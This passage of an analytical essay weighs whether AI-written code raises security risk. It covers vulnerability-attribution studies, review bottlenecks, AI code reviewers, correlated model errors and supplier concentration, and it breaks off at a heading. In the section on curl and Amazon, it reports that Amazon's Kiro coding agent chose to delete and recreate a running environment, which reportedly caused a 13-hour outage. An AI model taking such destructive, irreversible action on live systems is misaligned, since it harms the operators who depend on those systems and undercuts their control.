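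The delay between writing a flaw and disclosing it probably matters more. Many of the vulnerabilities disclosed between May 2025 and March 2026 must have been in code from earlier years, when AI wrote much less. Claude Code's bot account, for example, made its first commits only in March 2025. Comparing these flaws with AI's share of commits in early 2026 therefore makes AI look safer than it is. If AI wrote only 0.7% of the code in which people were finding flaws, we would expect 78 cases even if its code were exactly as risky as human code.

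Finally, the commits and the advisories come from different kinds of software. Public commits include work on many hobby projects that nobody checks for vulnerabilities, while advisories mostly concern software with users. AI's share of commits may be lower in that software than on GitHub as a whole.

The table shows how much the result depends on two unknowns, AI's share of the relevant code and the true number of cases. Each entry is the number of cases divided by the number expected if AI code were as risky as human code, so 1 means equal risk. The calculation assumes that all the cases are among the 11,200 vulnerabilities with a traceable fix.

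| AI's share of the relevant code | 78 cases | 400 cases | 700 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.17 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 0.7% | 1.0 | 5 | 9 |

The 9 in the corner of the table is unlikely to be right. If hundreds of flawed AI commits have no signature, many sound ones presumably have none either, so AI's true share must be higher than its visible share. But even without the 9, the same data are compatible with AI code being anywhere from much safer than human code to several times as dangerous.

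### Starting from the code

Other researchers start with a large body of code, work out which parts AI wrote, and look for weaknesses in those parts. Their results depend on how they identify the AI-written code.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Code in the Wild*, used a detector that guesses from a file's text whether AI wrote it. They applied it to changes made between 2022 and mid-2025 in the 1,000 GitHub repositories with the most stars (users' bookmarks), and to more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs. The detector labelled 45% of TypeScript files, 27% of C files and 25% of Java files as AI-generated. The share was 39% for documentation, 34% for core logic, 22% for tests and 10% for configuration and data. These figures fit poorly with the abstract, which describes core logic as mostly human and lists tests among the places where AI code concentrates.

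The detector attributed more than 75% of the vulnerabilities to people. Those it attributed to AI were about as severe, with a median score of 7.0 out of 10, compared with 7.1 for the human ones. But attackers could reach 86.8% of the AI vulnerabilities over a network, compared with 80.8% of the human ones.

The detector isn't accurate enough to support these results. In a test on equal numbers of human and AI files, it was right about 72% of the time, with errors split almost evenly between the two groups. At that rate, it would label about 29% of purely human files as AI-generated, so it could have produced the Java and C figures even if AI had written none of those files. It also attributed 60% to 68% of contributions in 2022 to AI, although ChatGPT came out only late that year. Many of the "AI" vulnerabilities were probably mislabeled human ones, so the similar severity scores are unsurprising.

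Wang and colleagues also state that AI-introduced defects persist longer and spread to more files when review is shallow. This would matter a great deal for the argument about verification, but they give no durations to support the claim.

Explicit labels avoid most of the false matches but give a less representative sample. For *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) searched GitHub in February 2024 for phrases such as "by ChatGPT". They narrowed 82,413 results to 7,703 files in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, then dropped 586 in which the phrase was not in a comment. A scanner found at least one weakness in 861 of the remaining 7,117 files, which is the 12.1% rate mentioned in the previous section. Excluding tools with only a handful of files, the rate was 16% to 19% in Python, about 9% in JavaScript and 3% to 7% in TypeScript.

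More than 90% of the files credited ChatGPT, in versions that are now almost three years old. Schreiber and Tippe suspect that people who credit an AI tool in a comment are often students or beginners. They also counted everything below the comment as AI-generated, but the first weakness typically came 43 lines below it, where the programmer may have gone back to writing without AI. They had no human-written files for comparison.

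The largest of these studies, *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), followed the flaws over time. It covered 302,579 commits with signatures of Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin, from 6,299 repositories with at least 100 stars each. The researchers scanned the code before and after every commit and attributed a problem to the AI tool only if the problem was new and on a line the commit had changed.

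They found 484,366 problems. Of these, 89.3% were "code smells", such as unused variables, which don't break code but make it harder to maintain, and 6.0% were errors that could make a program fail. The remaining 4.7%, or 22,687, were security issues, which came from 5,142 commits, about 1.7% of all commits studied. The most common security issue, with 8,677 findings, was path traversal, where text entered by a user can make a program open a file outside the intended folder.

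Some of the flaws were in well-known projects. In Microsoft's data-formulator, Copilot wrote code that pasted a user-supplied table name into a database query, the same mistake as in the shop example above. The flaw remained for several weeks. Many other findings are less serious, because the scanner also flags risky patterns that no attacker can use yet. Two of the researchers checked a sample of all kinds of problems by hand and found that about 86% were real.

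The 1.7% rate is consistent with the much higher failure rates in laboratory tests, because those tests mostly use tasks with a security pitfall. Developers may also have corrected some flaws before committing the code. *Between the Commits* (2026), a study of a codebase written entirely by AI, points out that repository studies cannot detect such corrections.

Liu and colleagues found that 22.7% of the problems they could track were still in the latest version of the project. The rate was 21.3% for problems less than three months old and 22.8% for those more than nine months old. This suggests that developers remove most problems either fairly soon or not at all, though the two age groups come from different commits and perhaps different tools. These rates cover all types of problem, so security problems may disappear faster or slower.

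Liu and colleagues found that AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but added about 1.5 times as many security issues as they removed. People who write new features may also add more security issues than they remove, but the study did not measure this. It deliberately left out a human baseline because commits without an AI signature may still contain AI code, which could make the comparison worse than having none.

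### Evidence that AI commits cause fewer bugs

Khosravani and Mockus compared AI with people, and their result favours AI. They took commits in which people fixed a bug and checked who had made the previous change to the same file. If AI and people cause bugs equally often, about 10% of these fixes should follow an AI commit in a project where AI made 10% of the commits. The actual share was 0.33 times the expected one for Claude Code, and 0.38 and 0.56 times for the open-source coding agents OpenHands and Aider. For Claude Code, the 10% in this example would therefore be 3.3%. On a sample of 357 cases, the usual line-by-line tracing gave the same answer 99% of the time.

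The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI commits generally cause far more bugs than human ones. It is less informative about security, because most bugs are not vulnerabilities and vulnerabilities can go unnoticed for years. The measure also leaves out fixes made by AI. Developers who write code with an agent probably use the agent to repair it too, and 55.4% of Claude Code's commits had messages that mentioned bug fixes, compared with 41.8% of human commits in the same projects. The measure may therefore miss mistakes that AI both made and corrected. Recent AI commits have also had less time to be fixed.

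### What a convincing estimate would need

To trace flaws to AI, researchers would first have to know whether a person or an AI wrote each piece of code. Signatures, comments and detectors all fail to show this reliably, in different ways. A company that logs what its coding agents do could match the logs to its commits. It would also need to record how much a person changed the code afterwards, since heavily edited code differs from code that nobody read.

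The human code would have to be comparable, too. A login system written by people will have more vulnerabilities than a colour picker written by AI, regardless of skill. A fair study would compare code of similar age, language and purpose in the same projects, and check all of it equally thoroughly. It would count flaws both per function and per line, since AI and human changes differ in size. In a small sample by Khosravani and Mockus, OpenHands commits added a median of 52 lines, against 28 for human commits.

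The third requirement is exposure time, or how long the code has been in use and open to inspection. Suppose researchers find 2 vulnerabilities in 100,000 lines of AI code after six months, and 10 in 100,000 lines of human code after five years. That is a rate of 4 a year in the AI code and 2 a year in the human code, so the AI code may be twice as risky even though its raw count is five times lower. Yearly rates are still a rough measure, because people tend to find the easiest flaws first. It would be better to compare both kinds of code at the same age, such as one year after release. Much of the code that agents have written since early 2026 has not yet reached that age.

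## The work of checking AI-written code

The evidence doesn't yet show whether AI-generated code is worse than human code. The argument's second premise, that the amount of code is growing faster than the capacity to check it, doesn't depend on the answer.

### Five ways to check code

Checking code involves several kinds of work, which establish different things. The insecure customer lookup from earlier, which pastes a visitor's text into a database command, is a useful test case for each.

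- Review. A colleague reads a proposed change before it goes into the shared code. The reviewer can ask what the change is for, and whether staff should be able to look up customers by name at all. But an approval doesn't prove that the reviewer read every line.
- Testing. Developers run the program on chosen inputs and learn how it behaves on those inputs. They find this flaw only if somebody tries a name with an apostrophe.
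- Scanning. Static analysis is cheap, so a team can run it on all its code as often as it likes. It will probably catch the pasted text. It has no pattern for a company's own rule that branch staff may see only their branch's customers. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, note that such tools miss flaws that depend on permissions or on how several services interact.
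- Audit. Specialists from outside the team examine a whole system and can find flaws that arise between its parts. Their conclusions apply to the version they saw, which the team may change the next day.
- Proof. A program checks a mathematical argument that the code meets a written specification for every possible input. A proof can rule out SQL injection completely, but only if somebody put that requirement in the specification.

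### Why checking can cost more than writing

People who write code by hand make many small decisions and usually remember why. For example, a change that removes the limit on password attempts for one type of account may be a deliberate exception for automated accounts or a serious mistake, and the code looks the same in both cases. An author who knows the reason can explain it to the reviewer in a minute. But if the author accepted the code from an agent without reading it, the reviewer has to work out the intention from old documents and neighbouring code, which can easily take longer than the agent took to write the change.

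*AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck*, by the security consultancy SRLabs, describes the problem of checking AI-written code. The problem is worst in code that enforces a policy, such as who may approve a payment, because such code can look right and still enforce the wrong policy.

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 there in the summer of 2026. Among those asked to compare the present with the time before AI tools, 49% said that code authors were more often unable to explain a change, and 26% said less often. One reviewer quoted a typical answer from code authors: "AI just did this and I left it like that." Another reviewer used to read trusted colleagues' work less closely but now treats every change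 as if an intern had written it.

Other answers were more favourable. Among respondents, 47% said that written descriptions of changes lacked necessary context less often than before, perhaps because AI now writes many of them, while 20% said more often. Respondents reported no clear change in how often missing explanations kept them from reviewing effectively. All of these answers rely on memory, and about 9% of the developers invited took part.

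One remedy is specification-driven development, in which people write down what the program must and must not do before the AI generates code to fit. *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (Alenezi, 2026) cites an enterprise study that reported 73% fewer security defects when the specification included fixed security rules. The specification also gives the reviewer something to compare the code with, although it takes time to write.

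### A model of escaped flaws

A simple formula gives the number of flaws that get past review:

escaped flaws = changes × flaw rate × (1 − share reviewed × detection rate)

The flaw rate is the share of changes that contain a flaw, and the detection rate is the share of flaws that reviewers notice in the changes they read. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Situation | Changes | Flaw rate | Share reviewed | Detection rate | Escaped flaws |
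|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 5% | 90% | 60% | 23 |
| Triple the output, same review hours | 3,000 | 5% | 30% | 60% | 123 |
| The same, with half the flaw rate | 3,000 | 2.5% | 30% | 60% | 62 |
| The same, with perfect reviewers | 3,000 | 5% | 30% | 100% | 105 |

In each of the first two rows, the reviewers read 900 changes and catch 27 flaws, so all 100 additional flaws escape.

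The number of escaped flaws can rise even if AI code is no worse per change, as in the earlier example of a company that doubled its output. To get back to 23 escaped flaws without more reviewing, the flaw rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9%. Better reviewers would not help much, because most of the flaws are in changes that nobody reads.

The model assumes that reviewers choose changes at random. If they could pick the riskiest 30%, and those contained 80% of the flaws, 78 flaws would escape instead of 123. Many teams seem unable to choose that well. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, 68% said that reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). The model also leaves out testing and scanning, which catch some flaws without using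 reviewers' time.

The problem of checking a growing amount of code is older than AI. According to NCSC figures reported by ITPro, the amount of new code doubles every 42 months. At that rate, it triples in about five and a half years, and checking has to triple with it. At least one company has tripled its output of code changes in about one year.

### What companies have measured

That company, a mid-sized maker of business software, gave researchers its internal records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of changes per engineer with AI, and the company met it ten months later. This table compares approximate figures for early 2025 and April 2026.

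| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number of changes | 1× | 3.1× |
| Number of reviewers | 1× | 1.5× |
| Changes that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Each reviewer handled about twice as many changes as before, and most of the increase came from approvals without comment. Changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month.

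With these growth and review figures, and the invented 5% flaw rate and 60% detection rate, the model predicts that escaped flaws will rise from 23 to 92, or from 2.3 to about 3.0 per 100 changes. The company's records show no such decline in quality, as the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly.

This is the best evidence against the premise, and it has several possible explanations. The AI reviewers may have caught the flaws in code that people no longer read. The human reviews that were dropped may never have caught much. Or the flaws may not have come to light yet, which is especially likely for vulnerabilities, since a program with a security hole usually works normally. He et al. warn that many defects and incidents never lead to a reversal. And if three times as many changes go in, a constant rate of bad changes means three times as many bad ones.

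Faros AI, a vendor of tools for measuring engineering work, has data on many more companies. According to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), its 2025 records covered more than 10,000 developers. Teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more changes, and the average change was 154% larger. Review time rose by 91%, but bugs rose by only 9%. If all these figures describe the same teams, the number of known bugs per change fell by about 45%. But bug counts include only bugs that someone noticed and recorded, and the teams that adopted AI heavily may already have differed from the others.

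### What developers and managers report

Surveys cover more organisations than company records do, but most come from companies with something to sell. Two widely repeated figures come from Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), which found that 96% of developers don't fully trust AI code to be correct and that only 48% always check it before committing it. Sonar calls the result "verification debt", a term it credits to Werner Vogels, the technology chief of Amazon Web Services (AWS).

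Both numbers depend on a strict reading of the answers. The 96% are all the respondents who did not "completely agree" that they trust AI code, and a sensible developer might not completely trust human code either. The 48% are those who chose "completely agree" when asked whether they always check AI code, and another 27% somewhat agreed. The same survey offers a more informative comparison, in which 38% found AI code harder to review than a colleague's code and 27% found it easier. The difference is modest. The answers date from October 2025, and Sonar, which ran the survey, sells code-checking tools. The survey also bears on essential services, because 58% of respondents said their teams used AI on business-critical or mission-critical software.

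Undo, which sells debugging tools, surveyed 300 engineering leaders at large American and British companies in July and August 2026. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% had experienced a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. Their engineers spent an average of 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code, and 79% of the leaders said they released software no faster than before AI.

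The 81% figure is a weak measure of risk because it counts companies with at least one incident. A company that releases 1,000 AI-assisted changes in six months has an 81% chance of an incident even if only one change in 600 causes one. The survey also gives no figure for incidents linked to human-written code. The working hours are managers' estimates of other people's time, and there is no earlier figure to compare them with. If AI cuts the time needed to write code, debugging takes up a larger share of the week even if nobody debugs for longer. The release figure is more useful because it suggests that the time saved writing code is often lost later in the process.

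### Two cases: curl and Amazon

The people who check code also have to check claims about it, and AI has made such claims easy to produce. A very large number of devices and applications include curl, an open-source program for transferring data over networks. For years the project ran a bug bounty, which paid outsiders who reported real vulnerabilities. Language models let people who didn't understand the code write convincing reports, and the maintainers had to investigate each one.

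In January 2026, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the bounty to reduce the number of poor reports and the work of assessing them. The project also tried taking reports through GitHub. On 25 February, as SRLabs recounts, Stenberg announced that curl would return to HackerOne, a specialised reporting platform, but the project did not bring back the payments. The maintainers returned because they needed to discuss reports without leaking details through automatic notifications, keep track of people who abused the system, and publish false reports clearly marked as false.

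The curl case concerns AI-written reports, not the quality of AI-written code. But the same few experts check both, so disproving false reports leaves them less time to review changes. Reports can also affect the code itself. SRLabs describes a change to OpenSC, a smart card library, that replaced a function because it attracted scanner warnings and CVE reports. A developer on a security mailing list saw this as an attempt to reduce the reports rather than a real security improvement.

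The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that an AWS service was interrupted for 13 hours in December 2025 after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a running system. The agent had chosen to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon disputed that AI was the cause and blamed user error, saying that access controls had given the engineer broader permissions than intended. It said that any tool or manual action could have had the same effect, and that the interruption affected only a cost-reporting service in one region.

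The two accounts are compatible, because the agent decided to delete and the permissions allowed it. Amazon later required peer review for access to live systems, so it apparently thought a second person's check would have helped, whether a person or an AI proposed the change.

### Overconfidence

Checking also fails when people believe it is unnecessary. In the best-known experiment on this, from 2023, Perry and colleagues at Stanford University gave 47 people security-related programming tasks, some with an AI assistant and some without. According to Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri's summary, people with the assistant introduced more security bugs and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

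In another 2023 experiment, Sandoval and colleagues asked 58 students to write a shopping list program in C. Those with an AI assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate at most about 10% higher than those without one. This result may be milder than Perry and colleagues' partly because they chose tasks such as encryption and database queries, where a plausible answer is often insecure. Both experiments used early models that only suggested code, so they are weak evidence about today's agents.

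A more recent experiment by Borg and colleagues tested how AI-assisted code affects the developers who later work on it. It had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers, and AI cut the median time needed to add a feature by 30.7%, according to Alenezi. When other developers extended the code, the experiment found no sign that AI-assisted code was harder to maintain, as He and colleagues note. This counts against the idea that AI code is always harder to understand. But the developers who first wrote the code had worked on it with AI, which is different from accepting an agent's work unread.

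One reason people trust AI code too much is that it looks tidy. Engineering leaders surveyed by New Relic, which sells monitoring software, rated AI code above their own staff's code at the review stage. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* (2026) reports that they praised its clean structure and consistent style. But the survey also found that AI code had almost twice as many critical problems as peer-reviewed human code once the software was running. Most of the teams often released AI code without checking it line by line, so the difference may come from the missing review rather than from AI authorship.

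Newman and colleagues describe a flaw that is easy to miss. An AI tool correctly fixed a problem in an email product, but the fix would have broken the way people view their mail almost all the time. The team noticed only after the change had gone into the shared code.

Developers today seem less naive than the 2023 participants. In Sonar's survey, 61% agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable. Many of those who skip the checks probably know the risk but lack the time. When Newman and colleagues asked reviewers to compare their work with how it was before AI, 42% said they felt pressure to review faster more often, and 13% said less often. Asked about reviewing less thoroughly than they wanted, 47% said they did so more often, and 19% said less often. If time is the main problem, warning developers about overconfidence won't help much.

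### Letting AI do the checking

Firms can also use AI to check the code, and some already rely on it entirely. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction at the software company StrongDM that humans must not review code, whereas the Debian project, which maintains a widely used operating system, requires human review. Kerner reports that 47% of respondents to the LeadDev survey said their organisations let AI agents review code those same agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI review, sponsored the survey.

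Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri tested AI reviewers at Airbnb, where they work. They collected real vulnerabilities found by outside researchers, hired testers and the company's own engineers. In one test, the AI reviewed the change that had introduced a flaw. In the other, it searched the codebase as it stood just before the fix. A second AI then judged whether the reviewer's findings would have dealt with the known flaw.

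GPT-5.5 did best on the individual changes, finding 57% of 40 flaws after some tuning of its instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on the codebase, finding 69% of 49 flaws. With so few cases, the margins of error are wide, at 42% to 72% for GPT-5.5 and 56% to 81% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. One model family was better at working out how an attacker could exploit an oddity, while the other read more files and searched more widely.

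A larger test, *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, used 265 flawed changes from nine projects, including the Firefox browser and OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the internet relies on. The eight models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. This is impressive because they had all got past the checks in place at the time. But it doesn't show that AI reviews code better than people do, because the sample leaves out flaws the projects caught before merging.

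In the escaped-flaws model, if an AI reads all 3,000 changes and finds 75% of the flaws, roughly what the best four models achieved, it misses about 38 of the 150. Human reviewers, who still read 30% of the changes, reduce that to about 31, which is far better than 123 and not much worse than the original 23. The calculation assumes that people and AI miss different flaws and that the team correctly fixes everything the AI finds.

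#### False alarms and wrong explanations

The second assumption is more doubtful. Reviewers have to separate real findings from false ones, and in the example they have time to check 900 changes. The AI correctly flags about 112 changes, which leaves time for roughly 790 false alarms. The reviewers can check every flagged change only if the AI wrongly flags no more than about 28% of the 2,850 sound changes.

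The test on 265 changes can't establish this rate because a warning that doesn't match the known flaw may be false or may describe another real flaw. But the researchers found that agents often wrote almost the same warning about a flawed change and about the version with the flaw fixed. A developer who receives that warning about the fixed version has to show that it is wrong.

In 68% of the misses, the models reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but described a different mechanism. A careful human might find the real flaw from such a report, but a coding agent that acts on it automatically would probably repair something else and leave the flaw in place.

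Specialized security tools did not reliably help. OpenAI's Codex Security found a share of flaws 8.3 percentage points lower than the same model did in OpenAI's ordinary coding tool, mostly because in some cases it reported nothing. Anthropic's equivalent found 7.7 points more but cost more to run.

Results from ordinary work are mixed. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, 78% of developers thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4% thought it had made them worse. But those who used AI for review had slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of changes than those who didn't, possibly because overloaded reviewers are the most likely to use it.

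#### Shared blind spots

Adding more AI reviewers has limited benefit because their misses overlap. In the test on 265 changes, all eight models missed the same 23 flaws. If just four reviewers each missed a quarter of the flaws, and their misses were unrelated, all four would miss only one flaw in 256, or about one in that test. The overlap is probably because some flaws are hard for any reader and because the models learned from similar material.

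The overlap could be greater when one model both writes and reviews the code. In the tests described earlier, models recognised roughly 70% to 80% of the flaws in their own code when asked to look again, so even self-review is useful. The remaining flaws include those caused by missing information, which another company's model would also lack. Teams can reduce the overlap by combining different models with scanners and tests, which fail in different ways.

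### How far proof reaches

Machine-checked proof avoids much of this problem, because the program that checks the proof is not a language model and accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules. An AI can write both the code and the proof, and the checker will normally reject a flawed proof. Reviewers then need to read only the specification, which can be much shorter than the code.

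These methods have existed for decades, but people have used them on little software. Alenezi notes that they can guarantee correct behaviour but have worked poorly on large programs and on requirements that are hard to express formally. The best-known success is seL4, the core of an operating system. Its developers needed about 20 person-years to prove fewer than 10,000 lines of C correct, finishing in 2009. AI that writes proofs could greatly reduce this work. It would help most with small, widely shared components whose correct behaviour is easy to state, such as encryption libraries and programs that read incoming data.

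A proof can't show that the specification is right. If a specification for OpenClaw had required it to accept any display name on the owner's list, a proof would have confirmed that it did. Strangers could still have got in unless someone had noticed that users pick their own display names.

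## Shared flaws and shared suppliers

Some flaws get past every check, and they do more damage when many organisations share them or depend on the one company that has them. The argument's third premise is that AI makes both situations more likely, because a few companies' models now write code for a large part of the economy.

### Common flaws and systemic ones

A systemic vulnerability is a weakness whose exploitation or failure would spread beyond the organisation that has it to many others. Many common flaws are not systemic. SQL injection is found all over the web, but an attacker who uses it to copy one shop's customer table gets nothing from another shop with a separate website and database. If both shops rent the same login service, a flaw in that service can expose them both, even if the flaw exists nowhere else.

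If 100 organisations each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year, an average of one will fail each year, whatever the cause. But the chance that many fail together depends almost entirely on what they share.

| Cause of failure | Average failures a year | Chance that 10 or more fail in a year | Chance that all 100 fail in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate causes | 1 | 1 in 13 million | Practically zero |
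| Separate causes for nine-tenths of the risk, one shared cause for the rest | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| One cause shared by all | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Four suppliers with 25 customers each | 1 | 3.9% | 1 in 100 million |

With separate causes, the probability of exactly *k* failures in a year is C(100, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(100−*k*), where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* organisations out of 100. Summing this from *k* = 10 to 100 gives the probability that at least 10 organisations fail in the same year, which is about 0.000000076, or one in 13 million. With one shared cause, all 100 organisations fail together in one year out of 100 on average, and none fail in the other years.

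The second row is probably the most realistic. Only a tenth of each organisation's risk comes from the shared cause, but a mass failure is about 13,000 times as likely as it would be without a shared cause. Everyday failures would not reveal this, because most of them would still be unrelated.

A hundred organisations failing at once is usually worse than the same number of failures spread over a century. If one water company's systems fail, its neighbours can lend engineers and tankers, but they can't if their own systems have failed too. This is the main reason to divide the hundred organisations evenly among four suppliers instead of having them all rely on one. Large failures then happen almost four times as often, but nearly all of them would leave 75 organisations working.

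### The monoculture argument

Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) made the best-known early case against this kind of sharing in *CyberInsecurity*. They compared the dominance of Microsoft Windows to a farming monoculture, a single crop that one disease can wipe out. They cited a market estimate that Windows made up 94% of consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002.

Geer and colleagues argued that an attack threatens a whole society only if it hits a unique and indispensable system, such as flight control, or if it spreads by itself from one machine to the next. A country can concentrate its defences on a few unique systems, but not on millions of ordinary computers. The Nimda and Slammer worms had spread quickly because their writers could assume that nearly every target had the same flaws. A backup server protects a hospital against a broken disk, but a worm that can infect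 the main server can also infect an identical backup. Geer and colleagues therefore wanted governments to promote the use of more than one operating system.

Some critics objected that the paper's publisher was a trade association that had already warned about Microsoft during the American antitrust case, although the association and the researchers said they had reached their conclusions independently. Others doubted that software monocultures exist at all. Geer (2003) debated this question with Dave Aucsmith of Microsoft in *Monopoly Considered Harmful*. Two Windows computers can differ in version, settings and installed programs, so an attack that works on one may fail on the other. Nimda and Slammer show that these differences were sometimes too small to stop an attack.

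Another possible answer was to make copies of the same product differ. According to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006), Microsoft announced in March 2006 that Windows Vista would scramble some of its code to resist worms. Loading parts of a program at different places in each computer's memory makes an attack written for one machine likely to fail on others. Geer, who had lost his job after the 2003 paper, spoke of "total vindication". The change supported his diagnosis but weakened his case for breaking the monopoly, since Microsoft could add some diversity without losing customers.

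In 2021, the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan applied the idea to algorithms that make decisions. In their model, two employers hire from the same applicants, and each can rank them using its own staff or an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than either employer's staff, so each employer does better by using it, whatever the other does. Yet together they can end up with worse hires than if both had relied on staff. Once the first employer has hired the top applicant on the shared ranking, the second gets the algorithm's next choice, whereas its own staff would have judged the remaining applicants independently.

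The result depends on the details of the market. In a 2024 model of a market with many employers, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg found that, under typical assumptions, a shared algorithm led employers to hire less suitable people, but more applicants got the job they most wanted. The hiring result doesn't apply directly to software, because companies that use the same coding model aren't competing for a limited supply of functions. But the same conflict between private and public interest exists there. A company that picks the most accurate model gets the full benefit of having fewer flaws, but bears only a small part of the harm if its choice makes a nationwide failure more likely.

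### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running Falcon, its program for detecting intruders. Part of Falcon runs deep inside the operating system, so Windows crashed with it. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines. Airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres were disrupted that day, though no attacker was involved.

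The update contained rules that referred to 21 pieces of data, but Falcon supplied only 20. When it tried to read the twenty-first, it read past the end of the list. This is an out-of-bounds read, the same kind of mistake that CSET tested AI models for.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the machines could no longer start normally, and staff had to repair them by hand over several days. The 8.5 million affected machines were less than 1% of all Windows computers. Geer and colleagues had worried about software that nearly everybody used, but this update disrupted essential services through a much smaller share of computers, because so many of the large organisations that provide those services had chosen the same supplier. A supplier's market share is therefore a poor guide to the damage it could do.

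CrowdStrike later began releasing such updates in stages, so that a fault would appear on a few machines before it reached the rest. AI providers can do the same when they change a model that runs on their own servers. But staged releases work best against faults that show up immediately, such as crashes. If a new version of a model writes slightly less secure code, customers may not notice for months.

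### The same mistakes in unrelated software

Two unrelated companies can end up with the same flaw if they ask the same model for the same function. Wang and colleagues used a detector to identify AI-generated code and reported that nearly identical insecure templates recur in it across unrelated projects. They suggest that these flaws spread through shared models rather than shared maintainers. The finding warrants further investigation, but it doesn't show how large the problem is, because they don't give the number of templates or projects or compare this repetition with that in human-written code.

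The figures for individual weaknesses are a little more informative. The detector attributed to AI 50.7% of cases of CWE-1236, in which a spreadsheet may run a user's text as a formula, and 43.1% of cases of CWE-916, weak protection of stored passwords. It would mislabel roughly 29% of human files, and both figures are well above that, so error alone probably doesn't explain them. However, these are the two highest shares among many types of weakness, and some would be high by chance.

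Wang and colleagues conclude that models repeat a "narrow set of insecure idioms". Among the weaknesses most often attributed to AI, about 63% involved input handling and only about 10% involved access control. This fits the idea of shared flaws, because code that handles input is much the same in every company, while rules about who may see which records differ.

A flaw in a repeated template is harder to exploit than a flaw in a shared library. If thousands of products contain the same faulty library, an attacker can look for the affected version and use much the same attack on all of them. Copies of a template are in different programs, so the attacker has to find each one and adapt the attack to it, which makes the flaw a common vulnerability more than a systemic one. But a library's maintainers can publish one patch and use a CVE to alert users to install it. There is no such patch for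 the template, and no list of the companies that have it. AI tools that search for flaws could also make the copies much easier for attackers to find.

#### Models from different companies

Using several companies' models would reduce shared flaws only if the models made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined this using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public rankings of models. Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so the paper measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

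On one of the rankings, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree only a third of the time. More accurate models, including those from different companies, agreed on wrong answers more often.

Part of this agreement may be harmless. Some wrong answers tempt people too, and some answer keys contain mistakes, so two good models can agree on a "wrong" answer that is actually right. Exam questions are also very different from programming. In the more relevant tests described earlier, coding agents from different companies often failed on the same tasks, and AI reviewers missed some of the same flaws. Those tasks and flaws may just have been hard, but the results give little reason to expect a second company's model to avoid most of the first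 one's mistakes. If the pattern in the exam answers also holds for code, better models will make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes will be the same across companies.

However, Sun and colleagues found that agents imitate the code around them, which may make flaws more alike within a company and less alike between companies.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A shared supplier can cause trouble even if its models write perfect code, because customers can lose access to them. This happened in June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic, the American company behind Claude, to withdraw its two most advanced models.

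On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners, who used it to find and fix software flaws. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. It reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy* (2026).

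| Customers | Lost access | Regained access |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 users worldwide | 12 June | From 1 July |
| US companies and agencies approved to use Mythos 5 | 12 June | After the government's approval on 26 June |
| Other Mythos 5 partners, including those abroad | 12 June | Still waiting on 30 June |
| Users of Anthropic's other models | Not affected | Not affected |

*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the return dates. Customers who used Fable 5 through the cloud services of Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to restore it there too. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) explains that the approval of 26 June also covered the foreign employees of the approved organisations and of Anthropic.

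#### A dispute between supplier and government

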